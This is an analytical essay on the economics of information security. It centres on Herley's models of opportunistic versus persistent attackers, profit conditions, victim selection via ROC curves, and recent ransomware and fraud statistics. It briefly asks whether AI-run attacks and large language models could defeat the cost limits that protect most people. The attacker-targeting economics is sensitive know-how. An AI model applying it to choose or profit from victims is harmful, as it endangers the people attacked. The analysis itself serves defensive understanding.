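# The economics of information security: opportunistic attackers and the persistent AI adversary

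## Two models of the attacker

The economics of information security is the study of how costs, gains and incentives shape attacks on computers and the defences against them. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it together since about 2001. Much of their work concerns who pays for protection and who bears the loss when it fails. Some of it concerns what an attack costs the attacker, what it brings in, and which victims are worth the trouble.

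Security people like to say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, and most people's computers have many weak links. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why, then, everyone isn't hacked every day. Two billion people were using the Internet, and most of them neglected even basic defences, yet they still seemed to get more good from it than harm. Herley suspected that the reason was economic rather than technical.

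The online population has tripled since then, to 6.3 billion as estimated by the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026). Its security habits have not obviously improved. In the yearly surveys behind CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026), the share of people who always install software updates at once fell from 44% to 31% over five years. Regular use of multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password, fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025. That drop is so steep that a change in the question or the sample may account for some of it. Ignorance explains only part of these habits, since 21% of people in CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026–2027* (2026) know how to create strong passwords but don't do it.

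As for harm, the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* estimates 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (hacking and viruses) in the year to June 2026, 23% more than a year earlier but 54% less than in the year to March 2017. That is fewer than two incidents per hundred people in a population of roughly 50 million aged 16 and over. Fraud, much of which involves no break-in, adds another 4.5 million incidents. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026), the press release for the first of the two CybSafe reports, gives a much higher figure. The surveys surely differ in what they count as victimisation and over what period, but 44% is too high to call cybercrime rare, though it is still far from everyone being harmed every day.

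### The traditional threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. In the traditional model, Alice is protecting something that Mallory wants, and Mallory has a list of possible attacks. Blocking every attack on the list is sufficient to keep Alice safe. It is also necessary, because if she misses one, Mallory will work down the list until he reaches it.

The second step works only if Mallory is a persistent attacker, one who keeps trying a chosen target after failures and never moves to an easier one. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls such an attacker "sufficiently motivated". Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, had already listed the further assumptions that the attacker knows Alice's strategy and adapts to it, and that Alice, who must guard against everything, needs an unlimited budget.

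In *Security Economics* (2012), a personal history of the field, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains why researchers first assumed an all-powerful attacker. The early Internet belonged to academics, and there were no attacks to study. Researchers had to imagine everything that could go wrong, so they reasoned about an opponent who could intercept and alter every message. Criminals came online after the dot-com boom. Researchers could then study what attackers actually did, and it was too expensive to prepare for the all-powerful opponent everywhere.

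The older way of thinking still survived. Herley quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who says a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, including ones the defender has never heard of, and the security writer Bruce Schneier, who jokes that the only secure computer is unplugged, set in concrete and buried.

Herley's first objection is that two billion users cannot each have a persistent attacker of their own, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers. Even if there were two million, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The traditional model can therefore be true of some users, but not of all of them at once.

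He then considers the consequences for someone who believes it anyway. If Alice must block every attack, blocking nine out of ten is worth no more than blocking none. Herley quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson: "There's no resting place on the road to perfection." By this reasoning, a person who turns on automatic updates but reuses an old password has gained nothing.

The traditional model also gives Alice no way to make trade-offs. She has to block every attack on the list, so she has no basis for ranking keylogging (software that records what a person types) above shoulder surfing (someone watching them type), even though common sense suggests that keylogging is a bigger threat to most people. If she has one free hour for security, the model doesn't help her decide how to use it. New attacks also keep appearing, so she can never block them all, and if blocking only some is worthless,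 she might as well do nothing.

Herley himself raises the objection that this attacks a position nobody holds. Hardly anyone thinks that all effort short of perfection is wasted, and the textbook that tells readers to expect an intruder to use any available means also tells them to protect things in proportion to their value. Herley replies that the second principle weakens the first without specifying how much or when. A defender who accepts both still doesn't know which attacks to ignore.

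That reply seems right and may hold up longer than the counting argument, which has two gaps. An individual Alice cannot tell from the count whether she is one of the few with a Mallory of her own. The argument also assumes that each attacker has one person's time and attention, which is reasonable for human criminals.

### Finite gains and positive costs

Herley's alternative is an attacker who wants money. His gains are finite, and he incurs costs in choosing a victim, in getting in, and in turning that access into money he can keep (monetisation). His average gain over all attempts, including failures, must exceed his average cost. He is usually an opportunistic attacker, who takes whichever targets are cheapest relative to their yield and has no stake in any particular one. On this account, most badly defended people escape harm because attacking them isn't profitable.

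The two models would agree if the prize were infinite or attacks cost nothing. An attacker would then have no reason to leave anyone alone, and Alice would again have to block everything. Herley thinks neither condition ever holds. If attacks were free, he argues, we would expect spam to swamp all other traffic and would have to explain why there is so little of it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. For example, a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the company's database has a vulnerability, and a script that enters the right commands in the form to copy the customer list is an exploit. Developing an exploit takes effort, so a flaw can go unused for years if nobody thinks it is worth exploiting.

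Expected value is the average result over many tries, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An attack that brings in $1,000 once in every hundred attempts and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $10 per attempt before costs. If each attempt costs $15, the attacker loses $500 on every hundred, even though the one success looks profitable on its own.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same effort. If a criminal could earn $200 from a day spent attacking one firm and $300 from a day spent attacking another, he should leave the first firm alone, even though attacking it would be profitable. A defence can therefore succeed without being unbreakable if it makes some other use of the attacker's day look better, but that isn't enough against someone who wants only the first firm.

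Economic bounds are limits on attacks that come from cost, gain, choice of target or expected penalty. They can hold even where an attack is technically easy.

Herley's attacker is rationally bounded. He may calculate perfectly well, and he leaves most people alone because attacking them would lose him money. This is easily confused with the older idea of "bounded rationality", a term that Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, coined in the 1950s for limits on the ability to calculate. In Simon's account, people lack the information, time and mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough.

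Two criminals might pass over the same small dental practice for different reasons. One has worked out that breaking in would cost more than he could get for the patient records. The other would have made a profit but didn't realize it, because he had ten thousand firms to look through and no good way of sorting them. The dentist can't tell which reason applies, but the first criminal would attack if attacks became cheaper, and the second would attack if he could analyze his targets better. Real attackers presumably face both limits at once.

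### Where the field came from

The usual starting point is Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. In one of its examples, which came from the economist Hal Varian, a computer user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect his own machine, but not even $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The damage to Amazon is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. Incentives like this partly explain why defenders spend so little.

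Anderson recalled that the idea took shape in May 2000, when he and Varian talked for about an hour after a dinner. About 17 people heard the paper presented at a conference in December 2001. In Wired's *Economics of Security* (2006), Schneier recalled that he and Anderson had stumbled on the economic view independently. Schneier also joked about burying the computer in concrete, so Herley was probably right that nobody takes the absolute view literally.

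The call for the first Workshop on Economics and Information Security invited 30 to 35 people to Berkeley for two days in May 2002. At that first meeting, Alessandro Acquisti used behavioural economics to analyse privacy, and argued that users' short-sightedness, a limit of the kind Simon described, was one of the things that kept markets from working well. The workshop became a yearly event, and Herley presented his 2010 paper there.

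Anderson's 2001 paper also contains a good argument for the traditional model. He imagines a large software product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find, on average. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the list of informers held on a British Army computer. He can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, which is enough to find about one bug. Brian defends the computer and has 10 million hours of testing a year, so he finds thousands of bugs, but they probably don't include Paddy's. Anderson puts the chance that they do at 10% after a year, though his own inputs give 1%, which is worse for Brian. Brian has to find every bug, because Paddy can get in with any one that he misses.

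Anderson considers three things that could reduce the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, or engineers might make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. He still concludes that attack is easier than defence.

Anderson and Herley can both be right, because they have different attackers in mind. Herley's attacker wants money and can move on to an easier target. Paddy, the attacker in Anderson's example, wants one list from one computer, so breaking into someone else's computer wouldn't help him.

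### What the economic model covers

Herley's argument covers financially motivated crime, so it leaves out attackers like Paddy. He calls the traditional model "appropriate in high-assurance settings", meaning systems where even one successful break-in is intolerable. A system that holds an army's list of informers is a fair example.

Restricting the model to attackers who want money excludes many others. According to a Google security guide, attackers may be motivated by fun, fame, activism, coercion, manipulation, espionage or destruction as well as financial gain, and one attacker can have several of these motives. Many attackers with these other motives only want to get in, so they can skip monetisation, which Herley considers one of the hardest steps for a thief.

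Herley discusses the case of Mat Honan, a *Wired* journalist. Attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly, and he thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, and that anyone who tried to make money from that access would have been disappointed. He may well be right about the money, but Honan's devices were still wiped. A victim can lose a lot even when the attacker gains little, so a poor return protects people only from attackers who care about the return.

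An attacker's focus is separate from his motive. NSRC's *Threat Modeling*, a set of training slides for network engineers, sorts attacks by skill and focus, and lists opportunistic hacks separately from targeted ones. A thief can target one rich victim purely for money, in which case he will stop when the costs exceed the prize. When an attacker wants the data itself, his stopping point depends on how badly he wants it.

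An AI system that attacks computers might spend very little on each attempt, which Herley's profit-seekers cannot do. It might also have a goal that requires something from one particular target, as Paddy does. Would the economic limits that protect most people today still hold against such a system?

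## Why most attacks must work at scale to pay

### The profit condition

An attacker makes a profit only if his average gain, E{G}, exceeds his average cost, C. Herley writes this profit condition as E{G} − C > 0.

If an attack succeeds with probability p and each success brings in V dollars, the condition becomes p × V > C, or p > C/V. A criminal who spends $50 on each attempt and takes $1,000 from each success has to succeed more than once in 20 tries. If each attempt costs him 5 cents, he has to succeed more than once in 20,000. If attempts cost nothing or the prize is unlimited, any chance of success is enough, so the traditional model applies in those two cases.

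Between these extremes, only the ratio of revenue to cost matters. Even a cost of a tenth of a cent per person is enough to stop an attack that brings in a twentieth of a cent per person. Herley therefore objects to rounding small costs down to zero. He points out that someone has to pay for the servers and set up the script, and that a script that finds dozens of victims one day may well not find dozens more the next.

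### Attacks on everyone and attacks on someone

Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if C(2N) is far below 2·C(N). Phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords, is scalable. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on a talk by Herley, an attacker who already has his infrastructure pays almost nothing extra to send ten million phishing emails instead of five million. Self-spreading worms are also scalable, as are web pages that infect visitors through a browser flaw.

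In a targeted attack, C(N) is proportional to N, because each victim needs separate effort. To watch people type their passwords, an attacker has to get close to each of them. To answer a stranger's security question, an attacker may have to find out where the stranger went to school. Herley also counts spear phishing, which uses information about the recipient, as a targeted attack. Most types of attack are targeted in this sense, although most of the attacks that people see are scalable. The Nigerian advance-fee scam is a mixture, since it begins with a mass mailing and then takes hours of correspondence with whoever replies.

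Herley takes a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. He assumes that it just broke even, so each email cost $0.000008. An attacker who spends an hour on each victim, with that time valued at the US minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for the same money.

The spammer could try to personalise his messages. In one experiment, 72% of recipients fell for a tailored phishing email, 4.5 times the rate for a generic one (16%). But the spammer earns so little per message that the same improvement would justify spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each. That buys about a hundredth of a second of minimum-wage work, so only a machine could do the personalising. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes attackers as choosing between attacking a few targets in depth and attacking many, and argues that large language models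 could let them do both.

Scale has drawbacks for the attacker too. Nobody can send a message to millions of people in secret, so a mass attack alerts defenders and other criminals, who copy it. The copying increases the supply of stolen passwords and infected computers, which lowers their value. Defenders can also try to make attacks harder to scale. A small charge per email would raise the attacker's costs with every recipient. Address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, makes it harder for one exploit to work on every machine.

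### The sum of everyone's effort

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio, explains why the weakest-link rule fails for mass attacks. An attacker targeting only Alice picks the attack with the best chance of working on her for its cost, so her security depends on her weakest link. But an attacker targeting a million people has to use the same attack on all of them, so he doesn't benefit if some are very vulnerable to a different one.

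The longer version, a chapter in Schneier's *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), gives the condition for profit as

(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker can take from her if she does, and s is the chance that her bank or another service provider stops the fraud anyway. The sum runs over all N people attacked. Since pᵢ falls as person i puts more effort into resisting this attack, the attacker's revenue depends on everyone's effort. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence. They admit the name is slightly loose, because extra effort by someone who is already safe makes no difference to the attacker.

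As a result, careless people benefit when others are careful. Suppose everyone except Alice switches to strong passwords, while she goes on using "abcdefg" for everything. Guessing passwords no longer pays, so attackers stop, and Alice is safer without having done anything. A bad habit is therefore most dangerous when many people share it. If everyone is careless in a different way, there may be no single form of carelessness common enough for an attacker to profit from.

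Florêncio and Herley's best-known example is the person who uses her dog's name as a password. A survey they cite found that 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date. Suppose it costs $10 to find out the name of someone's dog and try it on her bank account. Doing this to a million people costs $10 million. If one account in a thousand opens and yields $2,000, the attacker collects $2 million, a net loss of $8 million. Each successful attack yields $2,000 for $10 of work, but he can't know in advance which accounts will open. To break even, he would have to cut the cost to $2 a person or find a group in which five accounts in a thousand open.

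The figures in their own version are much worse for the attacker, even though a script does the research. They suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account per million people. Every attacker who tries this opens the same account, so if a hundred try it and the account holds $100, each can expect $1 from attacking a million people.

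These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three traits are unrelated. Someone who posts her dog's name may also be careless with her username and password. If the traits always went together, one account in a hundred would open instead of one in a million, and the attack would look very attractive. The example shows how such an attack can fail, but it is weak evidence that such attacks do fail. The survey data are more persuasive. About 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, but Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year, so something other than their passwords was protecting the rest.

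### Value that is visible and concentrated

A targeted attacker can still make money if she chooses people who are worth the trouble. Herley compares Carl, who runs scalable attacks, with Klara, who works on one victim at a time. Each earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share who succumb) and V is the average amount taken from each of those. If they spend the same amount, Klara does at least as well as Carl when

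(Yₙ/Yₛ) × (Vₙ/Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ/Nₙ

with n for her non-scalable attacks and s for his scalable ones. Her advantage in yield, multiplied by her advantage in value, has to make up for his advantage in reach. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and Klara takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, she needs ten times his success rate.

Carl's reach is 100,000 times hers, while personalising multiplies the yield by 4.5, so a better success rate is unlikely to be enough on its own. Competing with him for the same victims also gets harder over time, because his mass production lowers the value of whatever they both steal, while each of her attacks takes as long as before. She therefore needs richer victims, which requires that a few people hold most of the value and that she can tell who they are. If everyone were worth the same, or if nobody could tell who was worth more, she could do no better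 than choose at random.

Wealth and fame are concentrated and at least partly visible, which suits Klara. Concentration also protects most people from her, though, because few are worth more than the average. Herley says that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. But another chapter, which he wrote with Florêncio, says that the top 1% and the bottom 90% each hold about a third of the country's wealth. The remaining 9% would then hold the last third and average almost four times the mean, so the share above average is probably nearer 10%. His argument still holds at that figure, but several times as many people are exposed. Wealth is also only a rough guide to what a thief can extract.

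The comparison with Carl is also less discouraging for Klara than the huge ratios suggest. Herley's figures for pharmacy spam imply about 28 sales of roughly $100 from 350 million emails. Klara reaches only 386 people on the same budget, but she would match Carl's takings by getting $100 from 7% of them. She would then be earning the minimum wage, since Herley assumed that the spam only broke even. The small amount she can get from each ordinary person deters her more than competition from spam does.

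### Getting the money out

Herley first illustrates the difficulty of monetisation with a stolen bank password. Banks reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a money mule to accept the reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly, for example through Western Union. Many mules don't know they are helping a criminal. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce.

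The supply of mules then limits how much a gang can steal. A gang with 10,000 stolen passwords and 20 mules can empty perhaps 40 accounts, and another 10,000 passwords would not help. Herley thinks this explains anecdotal reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Fraud checks make theft harder still, because a bank may run several and the thief has to get past every one.

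Herley found the other things on a consumer's computer even less promising. In developed countries, criminals paid $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Bank passwords looked like the best consumer assets to steal, and "that best is not very good", he wrote. He gave one sentence to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays, and said it works best against people without good backups.

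### How targeted crime came to pay

Herley wrote that in 2014. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded losses of about $1 billion in 2015 and $20.9 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose from 288,000 to just over a million, but the average loss per complaint also rose, from under $4,000 to $20,699.

Florêncio and Herley warned against large estimates of cybercrime losses. In their chapter on surveys, they calculated that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people can add $10 billion to a national estimate. The FBI's totals don't have that fault, because they add up individual complaints without extrapolating to the whole population. But they still rely on what victims report, and they leave out victims who never complained.

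The breakdown by type of crime suggests that labour-intensive attacks have become more than a rarity. The averages here are the losses reported to the FBI divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
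| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The figure for phishing is probably too low, since a phishing email is often the first step in a crime that is recorded under another heading. Even so, the contrast fits Herley's distinction well. The mass attack produces the most complaints but small losses, while the crimes that need work on each victim produce fewer complaints and losses about 40 to 110 times as large. Herley didn't foresee how much money criminals would make from the second kind.

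Ransomware removed the need to find a buyer. A stolen customer list may fetch very little on a criminal market, but a company that has lost access to its files may pay a great deal to get them back. Cryptocurrency then let attackers collect payment without a money mule and without a bank that could reverse it.

The ransomware response firm Coveware found that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 and that the average payment was about $377,000 (SecurityWeek, *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*). Multiplying the two gives about $87,000 per extorted victim. This figure differs from E{G} because it leaves out break-ins that failed before anyone demanded a ransom, and companies that call in Coveware may be larger than most. But even a hundredth of that would pay for far more work per victim than the 10 to 18 cents an infected computer used to fetch.

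The extortion business has also split roughly along Herley's lines. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes cheap, high-volume campaigns against mid-sized firms and expensive, targeted intrusions into large ones. The high-volume campaigns demand less but are paid more often. In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom used targeted deception to steal confidential records from prominent law firms and threatened to publish them. The value of such firms' secrets is highly concentrated and easy for attackers to see. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a few large payments, many of them to Silent Ransom, raised the average payment to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000.

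Business email fraud is a better test, because it mostly does without cryptocurrency. A criminal poses as a supplier, a lawyer or the boss and persuades someone to send a payment to the wrong account. Bank transfers made up 86% of the transactions that victims reported to the FBI, so the old obstacles remain, as a case from 2025 shows. In March an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received fake instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a fraudster. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got the bank to freeze the money. In April a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank raised the alarm because of the earlier freeze, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. Other victims had also wired money to the account, so this mule lasted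 longer than the one or two transfers Herley allowed, but it failed once the bank knew about the fraud.

The crime still pays because the sums are so much larger. A mule who can be used for only one transfer is worth far more to a thief if that transfer is $1.3 million for a house rather than $2,000 from someone's current account. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion of transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%, but that equals only about 3% of all the losses reported that year.

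Investment fraud is the hardest case for the view that individual attention doesn't pay. The criminals approach someone through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, move the conversation to a messaging service, and show her fake profits until she has put in everything she can. When she tries to withdraw the money, they charge her invented taxes and fees. Reported losses grew from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, and 72% of the reported transactions were in cryptocurrency. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency versions and force trafficking victims to do much of the work. Each fraud therefore costs the groups less than it would at normal wages, and it often brings in someone's life savings.

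The profit condition itself did not fail, since nobody has shown that these criminals worked at a loss for years. But this is weak support for the model, because almost any crime that lasts will satisfy the condition once somebody fills in the right numbers. Herley's more specific judgements were less accurate. He expected little from ransomware, and he thought the pool of money in cybercrime was much smaller than people assumed. His survey of what a thief could steal covered consumers' passwords, accounts and machines, but much of the money turned out to be in firms and in persuading people to send it themselves.

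The parameters changed before AI had much to do with it. V rose as attackers began targeting companies and people's life savings. Ransom demands let them take a larger share of what the victim stood to lose, cryptocurrency made the money easier to keep, and forced labour held down C. Monetisation still limits some attacks. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026) examine attacks in which someone gains control over the shared record of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, and their main point is that "technical control is not cashable profit". The attacker still has to cash out through the market, under its settlement rules, before his gains lose their value.

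The parameters can also move back. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that total ransom payments fell by about 8% to $820 million in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%. But payments were probably flat, because the 8% compares a first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

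The US Treasury's figures, which are based on reports from banks, are similar in size. They fell by a third to $734 million in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, but it explains that some victims give no loss figure, others report to its field offices, and the total normally excludes lost business and repairs.

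It is harder to say whether victims have become less willing to pay. Chainalysis puts the share who paid at 78.9% in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid, close to the survey's four-year average. The two sources presumably count different victims, and gangs have a reason to exaggerate how many firms they have hit.

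If the count of claimed attacks is roughly right, the average attack brought in about a third less in 2025 than the year before. Launching more attacks at a lower return makes sense for a profit-seeker only if each attack also costs less than it did, and there is some sign that it does. The average price of ready-made access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to TodayOnChain. At that price, an attacker can afford to try firms he would once have left alone.

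## How attackers find victims worth attacking

Cheap access to a firm's network is useful to a criminal only if enough of the firms he tries pay him. Klara, who works on one victim at a time, has a similar problem, because she has to decide who is worth a day's work before she starts. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley worked out how hard that decision is and argued that attackers suffer from false positives too. A spam filter produces one when it blocks a genuine email, and an attacker has one when he spends effort on someone who yields nothing.

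### The attacker's two mistakes

In a population of N people, M are viable targets, meaning that attacking one yields more than it costs. The density of viable targets is d = M/N. An attacker makes a net gain of G from attacking a viable target and loses the cost of the attack, C, when attacking anyone else.

A victim is viable only if the attacker can get money out of them, so being rich isn't enough. Anyone can look up the hundred richest people in the world, but few criminals could profit from attacking them. A thief who steals a bank password but can't turn it into money has also picked a non-viable target.

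The attacker can't directly see who is viable, but he can see clues, such as where someone lives and works. Herley assumes that he can combine them into a single score that tends to be higher for viable targets. Criminals do seem to combine clues in this way. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), a study of sales on a market for stolen user profiles, found that no single trait explained what buyers chose. A profile that contained little of value could still be attractive if it came from a recent operating system.

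The attacker then sets a threshold and attacks everyone who scores above it. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets he attacks. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable targets he attacks. His expected return is

E{R} = (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

where the first term is his gain from viable targets and the second is what he wastes on everyone else.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting tp against fp for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left, where the attacker attacks nobody, to the top right, where he attacks everybody. A useful score makes the curve steep at first and flatter later, because the people at the top of his list are the best prospects. If the score is useless, the curve is a straight diagonal line.

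Herley's main example uses a score that ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The share of people with high scores who are viable can still be much lower than 90%, and it is close to zero if viable targets are rare enough.

### When to attack everyone, and when to stop

An attacker who attacks everyone has tp = 1 and fp = 1, so he makes money if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C. Rearranged, the condition is

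d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from each viable person must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure for the attacker to profit. This is the earlier profit condition, p > C/V, in different notation, since G = V − C.

If the condition fails, he has to be selective. Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few viable targets and a few duds, and he should stop when the duds cost as much as the viable targets bring in. At that point

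slope of the curve = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

The slope at any threshold is how many times more common that score is among viable targets than among other people. An attacker needs stronger clues before attacking when viable targets are rarer, or when a failed attack costs more relative to what a successful one earns.

Suppose a success gains nine times what a failure costs (G/C = 9) and one person in ten is viable. The required slope is 9 × 1/9 = 1. On Herley's 90% curve, the attacker should attack 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of the others. In a population of a million, that means 81,800 victims and about 164,000 wasted attacks. If each failure costs $1, he makes about $572,000, whereas he would only break even by attacking everyone.

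If only one person in a hundred is viable and nothing else changes, the required slope rises to 99 × 1/9 = 11, and the attacker should attack only 34.0% of viable targets and 1.3% of the others. He finds 3,400 victims instead of 81,800. The density of viable targets falls by a factor of 10, but the number of victims falls by a factor of 24 and his profit by a factor of about 32, to roughly $18,000. If he kept his old threshold, he would lose about $107,000.

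As the density of viable targets falls, the number of victims falls faster, because the attacker can profitably attack a smaller share of the viable targets that remain. The same score is weaker evidence that someone is viable when viable targets are rarer. For example, a person may have a score that is twice as common among viable targets as among others. If one person in ten is viable, the odds that she is viable are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If one in a hundred is viable, the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. With G/C = 9, the attacker needs a probability of at least 10%, so he attacks her in the first case but not in the second.

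A better score helps a lot. The table applies Herley's three curves to the same example, with G/C = 9 throughout.

| Density of viable targets | Share attacked, 90% score | Share attacked, 95% score | Share attacked, 99% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 55% | 82% |
| 1 in 900 | 5% | 21% | 59% |
| 1 in 9,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 32% |

Herley claims that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. This happens with the 90% score and G/C = 100, when density falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million. In a country of 200 million people, though, the number of victims would fall only from about four to none, so most of the protection already existed at the higher density.

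The collapse at low densities also depends on how the scores are distributed. Herley assumes two overlapping bell curves, one for viable targets and one for everyone else, so even a very high score leaves some doubt. But if some viable targets show a sign that nobody else shows, an attacker can pick them out however rare they are.

The same doubt applies to his argument for diversity. Suppose half the viable targets in the one-in-a-hundred example are open to one attack and half to another. Each attack then has half the density of viable targets, so the required slope doubles to 22 and the share attacked falls from 34% to 21%. With 20 different weaknesses, the share falls to 2%. This extends the point about passwords, that a bad habit is most dangerous when many people share it. The argument works well for habits an attacker can't observe, but less well for a flaw in a server, because the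 attacker may be able to scan the whole internet and see which machines have it.

### Learning to recognise a victim

An attacker who uses these formulas needs to know d, G/C and the quality of his own score, and he can learn them only by trial and error. In Herley's example, an attacker has a 90% score, a G/C of 20 and one viable target per ten thousand people, but he thinks he has a 99% score, a G/C of 100 and one viable target per thousand. Even if he uses the best threshold for the true figures, he will make nearly 7,000 times less than he expected.

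Attackers most need a good score when viable victims are rare, but that is also when it is hardest to build one. Herley reckons that building a 99% score might require hundreds of known victims to learn from. If one person in 100,000 is viable, finding even a hundred by chance would take about ten million attacks. The attacker therefore needs victims to build the score he needs to find them. Where viable victims are common, even a poor score makes money, and he soon has plenty of examples.

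Herley later used mammograms to show how hard it is to classify targets well. Mammograms flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, so a flag is 14.5 times more common among patients with cancer. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when one person in 10,000 is viable must find clues that are 500 times more common among viable targets. The comparison is a bit unfair to the attacker because doctors want to catch nearly every cancer, while he can ignore most viable targets and take only the most obvious ones, for whom the ratio should be higher.

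Even when the prize is large, an attacker may run out of money before he wins it. Suppose each attack costs $20, a success gains 1,000 times that, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker has $10,000 to spend. Herley puts the chance that the attacker runs out of money before his first victim at about 60%. This assumes every target has a chance of about one in 1,000, but only the least promising person above the threshold has odds that poor. With the 90% score, the average person above the threshold has a chance of about one in 410, which cuts the risk of ruin to about 30%. A risk of that size is still enough to make a cautious criminal raise his threshold and attack fewer people.

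Evidence from Zeus, a family of malware that stole from online bank accounts, counts against another of Herley's assumptions, that criminals don't learn from each other. He argues that a successful thief has no reason to help his competitors. Each copy of Zeus read a configuration file that listed the websites to interfere with, so anyone who obtained a file also got someone else's choice of targets. For *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton read four years of posts on criminal forums and found people sharing, selling, stealing and trading these files.

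In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues analysed about 11,000 Zeus configuration files from 2009 to early 2013. On average, the code that altered banks' web pages was more than 90% similar from one attack to the next. About 15% of the targeted domains drew 90% of the attacks. Very small banks mostly escaped, but above a certain size, bigger banks didn't attract more attacks. Half of the domains stayed on the target lists for four weeks or less, apparently because criminals kept trying new banks and giving up on them.

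Sharing saved these criminals some of the work of learning, but they still made many mistakes. They also never attacked more than a certain number of domains at once, even after the Zeus source code leaked in 2011 and newcomers could use it freely. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suspect a shortage of money mules, the same bottleneck that Herley found in password theft. If they're right, better information about targets would not have helped the criminals much.

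Some criminals can skip the learning stage by targeting people who have already lost money. Someone who fell for one advance-fee scam is a good prospect for a second, in which the scammer offers to recover the lost money for a fee.

### Why the scammer says he is from Nigeria

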